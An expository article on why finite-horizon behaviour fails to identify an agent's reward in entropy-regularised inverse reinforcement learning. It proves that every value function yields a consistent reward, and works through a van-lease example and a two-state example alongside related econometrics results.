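# Why finite-horizon behaviour does not identify a reward: every value function yields one that fits

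## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent pursues from the way it acts. A reward assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. The agent in IRL can be a person, an animal or a machine. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots.

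Often the observer wants the reward in order to predict what the agent would do if circumstances changed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics, includes the example of the Danish tax on new cars. The tax has been high for so long, with so little variation, that past sales are little guide to the effect of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and computed how people with those preferences would respond to other rates. Such predictions need the right reward, or one close enough to it, and a reward that merely reproduces the observed behaviour may not be close enough.

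An agent's behaviour does not always identify its reward. When the agent acts over a fixed number of steps and its reward may change from step to step, infinitely many rewards fit its behaviour, even if we know that behaviour perfectly. Each way of assigning long-run values to states gives one such reward.

### A decision problem that ends

Suppose a courier leases a van for twelve weeks. At the start of each week the van is sound, worn or broken down, and the courier either drives it or has it serviced. Driving brings in money and wears the van. A service costs most of a week's takings and usually restores the van to sound condition. After the twelfth week the courier returns the van, and its condition determines how much of the deposit the courier gets back.

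This is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, and it has the following parts:

- The horizon T is the number of steps, which run from 0 to T−1. Here T = 12.
- There are n states s (three conditions of the van) and m actions a (drive or service).
- The transition law P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action.
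- The reward r_t(s,a) is the payoff for taking action a in state s at step t. The subscript allows it to change over time, as it would if parcels paid better in December.
- The terminal reward g(s) is the payoff for the state in which the problem ends, here the deposit.
- The discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks later payoffs: one that arrives k steps from now counts γ^k times its face value.
- The policy π_t(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at step t.

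Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a decision process without its reward an "environment". The term is useful because the environment is the part an observer can hope to see directly.

The policy needs a time index even when the reward does not. Suppose a worn van earns €30 a week less than a sound one, a service costs €100 in lost takings, and a serviced van stays sound until the lease ends, ignoring discounting, breakdowns and the deposit. A service in week t then brings in 30 × (11 − t) over the remaining weeks. This is €120 in week 7, so the courier should book the service, but only €90 in week 8, so the courier should keep driving the worn van. The payoffs are the same in both weeks, but there is less time left to benefit from a sound van. (If the deposit were €150 larger for a sound van, a service would pay in every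 week, including the last.) On an infinite horizon, the time remaining never gets shorter, so an agent with an unchanging reward can follow one rule forever.

### The soft-optimal agent

A courier who simply maximises expected takings does one definite thing in each state and week, ties aside. Real records look different. Rawat and Rust point out that different people in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a model with a single permitted action per state cannot explain. The usual remedy in IRL is to suppose that the agent also values some randomness in its own behaviour. The measure of randomness is entropy, H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), which is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log m, when all m actions are equally likely. The agent then maximises

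E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t(s_t,a_t) + λ H(π_t(·|s_t)) ) + γ^T g(s_T) ],

where the sum runs over steps 0 to T−1 and the temperature λ > 0 sets how much a unit of entropy is worth. The policy that achieves the maximum is the soft-optimal policy.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the solution as a recursion that starts at the end. Set V_T(s) = g(s), and for each earlier step, from T−1 back to 0, compute

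Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + γ E[V_{t+1}(s') | s,a]

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ)

and, from the difference between these two, the probability of each action,

π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/λ).

People usually call these the soft Bellman equations. The first gives the total value of an action, Q_t(s,a), which is its immediate reward plus its continuation value, the discounted expected value of the next state. The second gives the value function V_t(s), the best total the agent can expect from step t onward, starting in state s and including the entropy bonus. V_t(s) is a smoothed maximum of the action values, at least as large as the largest Q_t(s,a) and at most λ log m above it. The third gives the probability of each action, which shrinks as the action's total value falls further below V_t(s) but never reaches zero.

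The second and third equations come from a small optimisation that the agent faces at every state and step. It picks probabilities q_a that sum to one and maximise Σ_a q_a (Q_a − λ log q_a). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η for the constraint, gives Q_a − λ log q_a − λ − η = 0, so q_a is proportional to exp(Q_a/λ). Dividing by the sum of these terms, which equals exp(V/λ), gives the third equation. Then Q_a − λ log q_a equals V for every action, so the maximised average is also V, which is the second equation. Kang gives the same proof for λ = 1 and notes that the objective is strictly concave, which makes the maximum unique.

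Some numbers may help. Let driving have a total value of 2 and a service a total value of 1. With λ = 1 the value of the state is about 2.31, and the courier drives with probability 0.73. With λ = 0.1 the courier chooses the service about once in 22,000 times, and with λ = 10 the choice is close to a coin toss, 0.52 to 0.48. Now add 5 to both totals. The value of the state rises by 5 and the probabilities do not move at all. Choices depend only on the differences between actions in the same state:

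λ log( π_t(a|s) / π_t(a'|s) ) = Q_t(s,a) − Q_t(s,a').

The level around which those totals sit leaves no trace in behaviour.

Economists derive the same formulas from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models the agent does not value randomness and always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a private shock that the observer cannot see. If the shocks are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the agent's actions appear to the observer with exactly the soft-optimal probabilities. Kang proves the equivalence for infinite horizons, and the one-step calculation behind it also applies at each step here. No record of states and actions can distinguish the two models, so results about what an observer can infer from such records apply in both fields.

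### The inverse problem

In the idealised inverse problem, the observer knows the policy π_t exactly at every state and step, and also knows the transition law P, the discount factor γ, the temperature λ and the terminal reward g. The only unknown is the reward r_t. A reward is consistent if the observed policy is soft-optimal for it, and the reward is identified if it is the only consistent one. Solving the decision problem maps a reward and an environment to a policy, and Rawat and Rust phrase identification as the question of whether one can invert this mapping.

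We treat the temperature λ as known because it fixes the units of reward. Doubling r_t, g and λ together leaves every ratio Q_t/λ unchanged, and therefore the policy too. An observer who did not know λ could not distinguish a courier with strong preferences and a strong taste for randomness from one in whom both are weak.

Even with all this information, an observer of choices can at best identify the reward up to a constant, meaning that all consistent rewards differ only by one number added to every state and action. Adding a constant c to the reward of every action in every state at every step raises the value of all states at a given step by the same amount, so comparisons between actions don't change. Without discounting, that amount is 12c at the start of the van lease, 11c a week later, and so on. For most purposes, identifying the reward up to a constant would be good enough.

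Identifying a reward from a policy is a separate problem from estimating the policy from limited data. Amin and Singh distinguish an observer who sees the agent's full policy from one who sees only trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the policy generates. Cao and colleagues likewise split the task into estimating the policy from observed actions and then inferring rewards from the policy. On an infinite horizon, the first step is conceptually easy. If every state keeps recurring and the policy never changes, one long trajectory is enough, because the frequency of each action in each state converges to the probability the policy assigns it.

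A finite horizon makes it harder to estimate the policy by counting choices, because each step happens only once per run. The observer sees only twelve choices in one lease, each made in whatever condition the van was in that week, while the policy consists of 36 separate distributions, one for each condition in each week. The observer therefore needs many leases, all by couriers with the same reward. If the van is worn at the start of week 2 in one lease out of ten, a thousand leases yield about a hundred observations of that distribution, and the standard error on a probability near one half is about five percentage points. If every lease starts with a sound van, the observer will never see what a courier would do with a broken one in week 0, but the idealised problem assumes the observer knows this too.

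*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives finite-sample guarantees for a reward reconstructed from an estimated policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with finite horizons and time-varying rewards, includes robustness guarantees for policies estimated from finite samples. More data can shrink the estimation errors these results cover, but a failure of identification exists even when the policy is known exactly, so more data from the same agent in the same environment cannot fix it.

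### Where the question came from

The question is older than reinforcement learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed it in control engineering as the problem of finding all performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is what this article calls a policy, and a performance index corresponds to the reward. Kalman gave a complete analysis for a linear system with a single control variable, a fixed linear control law and a quadratic cost with constant coefficients. Asking for all performance indices allows for more than one answer. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. By the early 2000s, according to Rawat and Rust, several of them had shown that choices do not determine preferences without further restrictions.

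In machine learning the problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, whom Cao and colleagues credit with the observation that it is ill-posed. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised the rewards that fit a given policy. Their setting had an infinite horizon, a deterministic policy and a reward R that depends on the state alone. In the form that Amin and Singh restate, the policy π is optimal exactly when

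(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^{-1} R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)^{-1} R lists the value of each state to an agent who follows π forever. The condition means that the agent would not do better in any state by taking a once and then going back to π.

Setting R to zero, or to any other constant, satisfies all of these inequalities for any policy. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, every action is optimal, including the ones it was seen to take. Amin and Singh add that observing the agent in more environments never rules out the zero reward, because it fits those observations too. If the reward may depend on actions, another solution is to assign 1 to whatever the agent did in each state and 0 to anything else, which makes the observed policy optimal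 by construction. Ng and Russell called this abundance of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and dealt with it by a heuristic, choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

The soft-optimal model rules out a constant reward in most cases. If r_t is constant and g is known, the soft Bellman equations give exactly one policy, and if g is also constant, that policy picks every action with equal probability. A courier who drives a sound van 73% of the time and services it the other 27% is not choosing with equal probability, so r_t and g cannot both be constant.

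## Why does every value function give a reward that fits?

Ruling out constant rewards still leaves infinitely many others. Suppose a courier with a worn van books a service. The courier may want a sound van because it will earn more in the remaining weeks, may enjoy a morning at the garage and not care about the van, or may hate the garage but put up with it because a sound van is worth a great deal. An observer can infer from the frequency of services only how the total value of a service compares with that of driving, not how each total divides into immediate reward and continuation value. If the observer raises the supposed value of a sound van and lowers the supposed reward for a service to match, the predicted choices stay the same.

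### The theorem

Write out the third soft Bellman equation with Q_t in full and take logarithms:

λ log π_t(a|s) = r_t(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s') − V_t(s).

The observer knows the left-hand side, the transition law and the discount factor, but not the reward or the value function. Cao and colleagues solve the equation for the reward and find that the value function can be any function that equals the terminal reward at the final time.

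**Theorem.** Take any policy that gives every action positive probability in every state at every step, and any function v_t(s), for t from 0 to T, with v_T(s) = g(s). Then the policy π is soft-optimal for the reward

r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) v_{t+1}(s'),

and v is the value function of that reward.

The same result appears as Lemma 1 in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, for λ = 1 and no terminal reward. The lemma also states that this reward is the only one with both π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function.

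Only the first term of the formula, the soft advantage λ log π_t(a|s), comes from the agent's behaviour. It equals an action's total value minus the value of the state, and it is never positive. The second term, v_t(s), adds the same amount to the reward of every action in a state. The third term subtracts from each action's reward the value that action will earn through the next state.

The theorem does not require v to be plausible. An observer of the van lease could fill a table of three conditions by twelve weeks with random numbers, put the deposit in a thirteenth column, and apply the formula. Under the resulting reward, the courier's observed behaviour would be optimal and the random numbers would be the correct long-run values of the van.

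### The proof

After solving for r, we still have to check that the soft Bellman equations, applied to this reward, return the v we started with. We prove this by working backwards from the end of the problem.

At the end, V_T = g by definition and v_T = g by assumption, so the two agree. Now suppose they agree at step t+1, so that V_{t+1} = v_{t+1}. Put the reward from the theorem into the first soft Bellman equation. The continuation value that the equation adds is exactly the one that the formula subtracted, which leaves

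Q_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s).

Put this into the second equation:

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ) = λ log [ exp(v_t(s)/λ) Σ_a π_t(a|s) ] = v_t(s).

The last equality holds because the action probabilities sum to one. So V and v agree at step t as well, and repeating the argument shows that they agree at every earlier step. The third equation then gives the agent's choice probabilities as exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/λ) = π_t(a|s), which is the observed policy.

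Conversely, no other rewards fit. Let r be any consistent reward, and let V be the value function given by the soft Bellman equations for r and g. The observed policy is soft-optimal for r, so the equation at the start of the previous subsection holds for r and V. Solving it for r gives the theorem's formula with v = V, so every consistent reward comes from its own value function. Two different value functions can't give the same reward, because r and g determine V uniquely. The consistent rewards therefore correspond one to one with the functions v that satisfy v_T = g.

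The proof works for any discount factor, including γ = 1, and however random the environment is. An infinite horizon has no last step to start from, so Cao and colleagues need γ < 1 and a longer argument there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to infinite sets of states and actions, such as positions and steering angles, and to transition laws that change from step to step.

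This works only if the agent takes every action with positive probability. If the agent never takes some action, the logarithm of its probability is minus infinity, and no finite reward makes a soft-optimal agent avoid an action completely.

### An agent that never looks ahead

When there is no terminal reward, the simplest choice is v = 0 for every state and step. The formula then reduces to

r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s).

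With λ = 1, the courier who drives a sound van with probability 0.73 gets a reward of −0.31 for driving and −1.31 for a service. Calculating these rewards doesn't require the transition law. The average reward in any state is Σ_a π_t(a|s) λ log π_t(a|s), which is minus λ times the entropy of the agent's choice. This exactly offsets the entropy bonus, so every state is worth zero. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one state over another and can choose well without considering the future.

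Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the myopic reward. Their proof matches each policy one-to-one with the class of all rewards that produce it, and the myopic reward is a representative of that class. They also consider min-max IRL, an algorithm that searches for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of optimal. If the candidates are the myopic rewards of some set of policies, the search is equivalent to fitting one of those policies to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood, whatever the sample size. The reward it finds is the fitted policy on a logarithmic scale.

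Economists had noticed the same possibility earlier. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit Manski with proving that every dynamic discrete choice model has a static equivalent, in which people ignore the future (a discount factor of zero) and still make each choice with the observed probability.

Some IRL methods make this choice implicitly. Maximum entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by its transition probabilities. According to Cao and colleagues, this amounts to assuming that each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which is how a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 behaves if its value function is constant. They conclude that many IRL methods tacitly treat the agent as myopic. The theorem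 shows that this assumption never conflicts with the observed policy, but also that the policy doesn't support it, since any other value function would have fitted equally well.

### Two states, two steps

A small example shows how different the fitting rewards can be. There are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying leaves the agent where it is, and moving always takes it to the other state. The agent chooses at step 0 and at step 1, and then the problem ends with no terminal reward. The discount factor and temperature are both 1.

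Suppose we know that at step 0 the agent heads for B with probability 0.8 from either state, so it usually moves if it starts in A and usually stays if it starts in B. At step 1 it stays or moves with equal probability, wherever it is.

The formula uses three logarithms: log 0.8 = −0.223, log 0.2 = −1.609 and log 0.5 = −0.693. The transitions are deterministic, so the sum over next states has one term. Here are three consistent rewards, with the value function that produces each.

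| | Likes the trip | Likes B | Paid to enter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_0(A), v_0(B) | 0, 0 | 1.609, 1.609 | 0, 0 |
| v_1(A), v_1(B) | 0, 0 | 0, 1.386 | 0, −5 |
| r_0(A, move), which leads to B | −0.223 | 0 | 4.777 |
| r_0(A, stay) | −1.609 | 0 | −1.609 |
| r_0(B, stay) | −0.223 | 0 | 4.777 |
| r_0(B, move), which leads to A | −1.609 | 0 | −1.609 |
| r_1(A, either action) | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
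| r_1(B, either action) | −0.693 | 0.693 | −5.693 |

In the column "Likes the trip", v is zero throughout and the reward is the myopic one. At step 0 the agent gets 1.386 more for heading to B than for heading to A, but once in B it is no better off than it would have been in A. We can check that this reward fits by computing the policy from the reward alone. At step 1 both actions have a total value of −0.693 in either state, so each state is worth log(2 × 0.5) = 0. The total values at step 0 are therefore the immediate rewards, −0.223 for B and −1.609 for A. Their exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2, which already sum to one, so they are the choice probabilities.

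Under "Likes B", the agent gets zero reward at step 0 whatever it does. At step 1 it gets 0.693 if it is in B and −0.693 if it is in A. The exponentials of these rewards are 2 and 0.5, so at step 1 B is worth log(2 + 2) = 1.386 and A is worth log(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. At step 0, heading for B therefore has a value of 1.386 and heading for A has a value of 0. The exponentials of these values are 4 and 1, so the agent heads for B four times out of five. The value of either state at step 0 is log(4 + 1) = 1.609, as in the table.

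Under the reward "Paid to enter B", the agent strongly dislikes being in B. At step 1 it receives −5.693 in B and −0.693 in A, which makes B worth −5 and A worth 0. But heading for B at step 0 gives a reward of 4.777, so the total value of heading for B is 4.777 − 5 = −0.223. The total for A is −1.609 + 0 = −1.609. These totals are the same as under the myopic reward, so they produce the same probabilities.

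So the agent may like going to B, like being in B, or dislike B so much that it goes there only for the money. In all three cases, it makes the same choices with the same probabilities in both states at both steps.

We can also write down directly what all the consistent rewards in this example have in common. At step 1 the two actions must pay the same in A, and they must pay the same in B, so write r_1(A) and r_1(B) for those payoffs. The remaining conditions are

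r_0(A, move) − r_0(A, stay) + r_1(B) − r_1(A) = 1.386

r_0(B, stay) − r_0(B, move) + r_1(B) − r_1(A) = 1.386.

The first two terms of each line are the extra reward for heading to B, and the last two are the extra reward for being there. These two amounts can take any values that add up to 1.386, the logarithm of 0.8/0.2. The three rewards split this total as 1.386 + 0, 0 + 1.386 and 6.386 − 5.

### How much freedom is left

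The example has eight unknown rewards, one for each combination of two steps, two states and two actions. Behaviour gives four equations, so four numbers remain free. These are the values of states A and B at each step.

In general there are Tnm unknown rewards. At each step and in each state, the observer sees m probabilities that sum to one, so only m − 1 of them are independent, and the policy supplies Tn(m−1) numbers in all. This leaves

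Tnm − Tn(m−1) = Tn

free numbers, one for each entry v_t(s) from step 0 to step T−1. For the van lease, there are 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 unknown rewards, 36 observed numbers and 36 free ones. Giving the courier more actions does not reduce the freedom. With ten actions there would be 360 unknown rewards and 324 observed numbers, and the difference would still be 36.

Subtracting the number of equations from the number of unknowns gives the right number of free dimensions here, because the one-to-one match between value functions and consistent rewards means that no equation repeats others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* writes the problem as a linear system, r + Φv = Ξ, where r lists the Tnm rewards, v lists the Tn values, Ξ lists the logarithms of the observed probabilities, and the matrix Φ contains the transition law and the discount factor. Any v gives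 a consistent reward, r = Ξ − Φv. The consistent rewards form a flat set of dimension Tn, like a line or a plane, inside the space of all rewards.

The reward would be identified up to a constant only if this dimension were one. In the van lease it is 36, and only one of those dimensions corresponds to adding the same number to every reward.

Economists usually describe the same freedom in terms of rewards instead of values. Magnac and Thesmar study two periods and choose one action as a reference. If we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks, the reference action's reward in the first period and its value in the second, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the observed choices. Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, extend this to any finite number of periods with rewards that change over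 time, provided the data cover the whole horizon. Once the researcher picks one action for each state and period and sets its reward to any number, the data determine all the other rewards.

This amounts to the same Tn free numbers. Let b be the chosen action and c_t(s) the reward we assign to it. The theorem's formula, applied to b and solved for v_t, gives

v_t(s) = c_t(s) − λ log π_t(b|s) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,b) v_{t+1}(s').

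Starting from v_T = g, we can compute v_{T−1}, then v_{T−2}, and so on back to v_0. Choices of c and value functions therefore correspond one to one.

Arcidiacono and Miller mention that empirical work commonly sets the reward for one chosen action to zero everywhere. If we do this for staying in the two-state example, we get another consistent reward. The reward for moving at step 0 is 1.386 in A and −1.386 in B, and all other rewards are zero. Under this reward, the agent is indifferent between being in A and being in B at step 1, but enjoys leaving A and dislikes leaving B. Setting an action's reward to zero therefore selects one of infinitely many accounts of what the agent likes, so it is not a neutral convention like choosing where to put zero on a thermometer.

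The count assumes that the observer knows the policy everywhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the observer has only trajectories, the rewards in states the agent never reaches are completely free. If every lease starts with a sound van, and the van can be in any condition a week later, the observer is missing two of the 36 distributions. The observer then has 34 numbers, and 38 remain free.

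### Most rewards do not fit

The theorem lets us choose any value function, which together with the observed policy determines the reward. It does not imply that any reward fits any behaviour. If we choose the reward first, the soft Bellman equations determine a single policy, which usually differs from the observed one.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent gets 1 for being in B at step 1 and nothing otherwise. B is then worth 1 more than A, and the agent heads for B with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731. The observed probability is 0.8, so this reward is not consistent, even though it correctly makes the agent prefer B. Giving the agent 1 for being in A instead would lower the probability to 0.27. If each of the reward's eight numbers is drawn from a continuous distribution, the reward has probability zero of satisfying the four equations.

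The observer cannot refute a claim that is only about the value of a place. Someone may claim that the agent detests B, and a large enough reward for going there will make this fit the observed policy. If they also claim that the agent gets no reward for the trip itself, the policy contradicts the combined claim.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Without this assumption, the claim that any reward fits is much closer to the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a policy cannot be uniquely decomposed into a reward and a method of planning. For instance, an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward, and an agent that follows a fixed routine regardless of its reward could have any reward. Knowing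 that the agent is soft-optimal excludes both possibilities and reduces the fitting rewards to the Tn-dimensional set above.

### Every policy has an explanation

Some reward always fits, although a given reward usually doesn't. The theorem applies to any policy with positive probabilities, even one that didn't come from an agent with goals. If someone rolled dice to choose the probability of driving for each condition of the van in each week, 36 numbers strictly between zero and one, a courier who followed them would be soft-optimal for infinitely many rewards.

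No policy of this form can therefore refute the model. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, draw the same conclusion from Magnac and Thesmar's result: without further restrictions on rewards, data on choices and states cannot falsify these models, which in that sense have no empirical content. So if an observer finds a step-dependent reward that reproduces the courier's policy perfectly, the fit is no evidence that the courier is pursuing anything. Only a model that might have failed to fit could provide such evidence. For example, Cao and colleagues note that some policies fit no reward that stays the same at every step.

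The theorem does not cover behaviour that depends on history as well as on the current state and week. Suppose the courier is more likely to book a service after two bad weeks in a row, even when the van's condition is the same. No reward of the form r_t(s,a) can account for this. But the observer can redefine the state to include the last two weeks' takings. The theorem then applies again, with more states and therefore more free numbers, as long as every action still has positive probability in each new state.

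The idealised problem takes the discount factor γ as known, but an observer who did not know it could not learn it from the policy, because the theorem holds for every value of γ. Arcidiacono and Miller remark that when rewards may differ from period to period, one can set the discount factor to one without loss of generality. In the two-state example, suppose the agent discounts step 1 by half and gets 2.079 for being in B at that step, instead of 0.693. B is then worth 2.773 on arrival and 1.386 at the moment of choice, so the agent again heads for B with probability 0.8. This impatient agent behaves exactly like a patient one for which B's reward exceeds A's by half as much.

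## Why does a known last step not remove the ambiguity?

A finite horizon with a known terminal reward does not remove the ambiguity, although it seems as if it should. The ambiguity comes from trading immediate reward against continuation value, and at step T−1 the only continuation value is the terminal reward, which the observer knows. It seems that the observer could therefore infer r_{T−1} from the last choice, compute each state's value at step T−1, and repeat this for step T−2 and so on back to the start. The agent can solve its own problem in the same order.

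This is right about the last choice. The difference in reward between two actions there is

r_{T−1}(s,a) − r_{T−1}(s,a') = λ log( π_{T−1}(a|s) / π_{T−1}(a'|s) ) − γ Σ_{s'} [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a')] g(s'),

and the observer knows everything on the right-hand side. Suppose couriers with a worn van in week 11, the last week of the lease, book a service half the time, and a service raises the expected deposit by €60. Ignoring discounting, a service must then pay exactly €60 less than driving in that week.

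### Where backward solving gets stuck

To work back to step T−2, the observer needs the values v_{T−1}(s). Calculating them requires the actual reward of at least one action in each state. The agent knows these rewards, but the observer knows only the differences between actions. For example, the observer may know that in week 11 a service pays €60 less than driving if the van is worn, and €90 less if it is sound. This doesn't show whether the courier would rather have a worn van or a sound one that week, because the courier can't choose the van's condition in week 11.

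The courier's choice in week 10 did affect the van's condition in week 11, but it also had an immediate reward. Say a service in week 10 raises the chance of a sound van in week 11 by 0.8. If the observer raises their guess of a sound van's value in week 11 by €50, they must lower the inferred reward for a service in week 10 by €40 relative to driving to keep predicting the same choices.

If the observer knew v_{T−1}, the differences at T−2 would follow, but v_{T−2}(s) would still be unknown, and the observer needs it for step T−3. Each step back adds one free number per state, for a total of Tn by step 0. The reward at step t depends only on v_t and v_{t+1}, so a wrong guess about v_t distorts only the rewards at steps t and t−1.

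In the two-state example, the procedure fails at step 0. From step 1, the observer learns only that the two actions give the same reward in each state. To work out how much of the 1.386 advantage of heading for B at step 0 is a reward for the trip, the observer would also need to know r_1(B) − r_1(A). That difference is 0, 1.386 and −5 under the three rewards in the table.

Miller (2023) points out a related mistake in the lecture slides *Identification*. Researchers often set one action's reward to zero and interpret the other rewards as differences from it, which Miller calls misleading except in a one-step problem. If the terminal reward is known, this interpretation is also safe at the last step of a longer problem.

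Even knowing the complete reward for the last step would not remove the ambiguity. If the courier's accounts showed what each action paid in week 11, the observer could compute v_11. The problem would then reduce to an eleven-week lease with v_11 as the deposit, and 33 of the 36 free numbers would remain. Knowing the last step's reward helps less as the horizon grows. In the two-step example, it would settle almost everything of interest, because only the values of starting in A and in B would be left.

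Magnac and Thesmar discuss this kind of assumption because applied researchers often treated the values of some actions at a terminal date as known. If a researcher fixes the values of several actions, the assumption is testable, because the choices at that date can contradict it. But they write that knowing the value of the reference action at that date "would fall far short of solving the underidentification problem", because the observer needs an assumption about that action in every period.

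### The same problem without an end

Cao and colleagues first prove their theorem for an agent that never stops, whose reward and policy never change and whose discount factor is below 1. For any function v(s) of the state alone, the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) v(s')

is the only one that has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function. There are nm unknown rewards and the policy supplies n(m−1) numbers, so n remain free. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the same count for an observer who sees a single expert. A courier who kept the van forever would leave three numbers free, compared with 36 for the twelve-week lease.

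Adding a last step, and telling the observer what happens there, gives twelve times as many free numbers because the finite problem allows a different reward at every step. Magnac and Thesmar count time among the observed state variables, so "worn in week 3" and "worn in week 4" are different states. The lease then has 36 states, and one free number per state gives 36 again. Requiring the same reward at every step would change the problem, because the time remaining would still shrink while the reward stayed the same.

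Without a last step to work backward from, the proof that v is the value function of the constructed reward takes a different route. Let V be that reward's true value function, and let h(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy. Substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equations leaves

exp(h(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) h(s') ).

In the state where h is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of exponentials whose exponents are all at least γ min h, so min h ≥ γ min h. For γ < 1, this implies min h ≥ 0. In the state where h is largest, the same reasoning gives max h ≤ γ max h, so max h ≤ 0. Hence h is zero everywhere and V = v. Cao and colleagues derive both bounds from Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a convex function with the function of the average, but the cruder comparison above is enough.

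With γ = 1, the two bounds are uninformative and any constant h satisfies the equation. On a finite horizon, the terminal reward rules out such a constant, so a known last step helps derive a value function from its reward even without discounting. The observer has a policy but no reward, so they cannot derive the value function this way.

Economists found the infinite-horizon ambiguity well before this theorem. Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, showed that in a stationary problem, where payoffs and the transition law don't vary over time, a broad class of changes to the payoff function leaves the solution the same. A survey, *Estimation of dynamic structural models, problems and prospects* (1994), acknowledges that the identification problem can raise serious questions about the credibility of policy analysis based on such models.

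Arcidiacono and Miller note that Rust's result extends easily to problems that change over time but does not specify exactly which payoffs are equivalent. Their later theorem, as Miller presents it, gives a formula for equivalent payoffs and a converse showing that there are no others.

### When the terminal reward is unknown

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows g. If not, v_T(s) is free too, and the number of free values rises from Tn to (T+1)n. For the van lease, it rises from 36 to 39 because each of the three conditions adds a deposit. Raising every deposit by the same amount, say €100, changes no choice, so the same rewards r_t still fit. The set of fitting rewards therefore gains at most n−1 dimensions, or two for the van.

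That is a small increase, but the observer also loses the one clean comparison the last step provided. If couriers service a worn van half the time in week 11, a service may pay €60 less than driving and add €60 to the expected deposit, or it may pay the same as driving and the leasing company may never inspect the van. Both explanations fit the couriers' choices equally well.

### Data that stop before the agent does

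Often the agent's problem has an end but the data do not reach it. An economist may have five years of records on workers whose careers last forty. Abbring and Daljord adopt Arcidiacono and Miller's distinction between long panels, which include the terminal period, and short panels, which do not. (A panel is a dataset that follows the same people over several periods.)

In a short panel, the value function at the first unobserved step acts like an unknown terminal reward. Suppose the lease records stop after week 7. The missing values v_8 then depend on four more weeks of driving and servicing as well as on the deposit. Knowing the deposit no longer helps much, because the observer cannot see the choices made after week 7.

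Magnac and Thesmar's theorem is about a short panel of two periods. They assume that:

- each action's payoff is a function of the observed state plus a private shock;
- the shocks in the two periods are independent, given the observed state and action;
- agents have correct beliefs about the transition probabilities;
- the observed state takes finitely many values.

The unknowns are the first-period rewards, the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the second-period values of all actions, which stand for everything that happens from then on. Fixing the discount factor, the shock distribution and the reference action's first-period rewards and second-period values leaves only one set of rewards for the other actions. The theorem also shows that any other choice of these fixed quantities fits the data equally well, with different rewards for the other actions. Magnac and Thesmar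 therefore describe this as the exact degree of underidentification. Apart from the discount factor and the shock distribution, it amounts to one number per state in each period.

Even without any assumption about the reference action, if the discount factor and shock distribution are fixed, the data identify the difference in value between two plans that start in the same state. Under one plan, the agent takes some action now and the reference action next period. Under the other, it takes the reference action both times. Both plans continue optimally afterwards. In the two-state example, with staying as the reference action, "move, then stay" from A is worth 1.386 more than "stay, then stay". This difference is the same for all three rewards in the table, although the step that provides the benefit varies.

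Magnac and Thesmar say their argument extends easily to any finite number of periods. Arcidiacono and Miller object that for models longer than two periods it needs an assumption about the value function, which itself depends on later payoffs, transitions and choices. The two pairs don't really disagree about the mathematics, since Magnac and Thesmar acknowledge that over a longer span their second-period values would only summarise future preferences. But the objection matters to a researcher who has to choose a number. They might have grounds for an assumption about what a service costs in week 8, but it is much harder to justify one about what a worn van is worth with four weeks to go, because that value already depends on what they are trying to find out.

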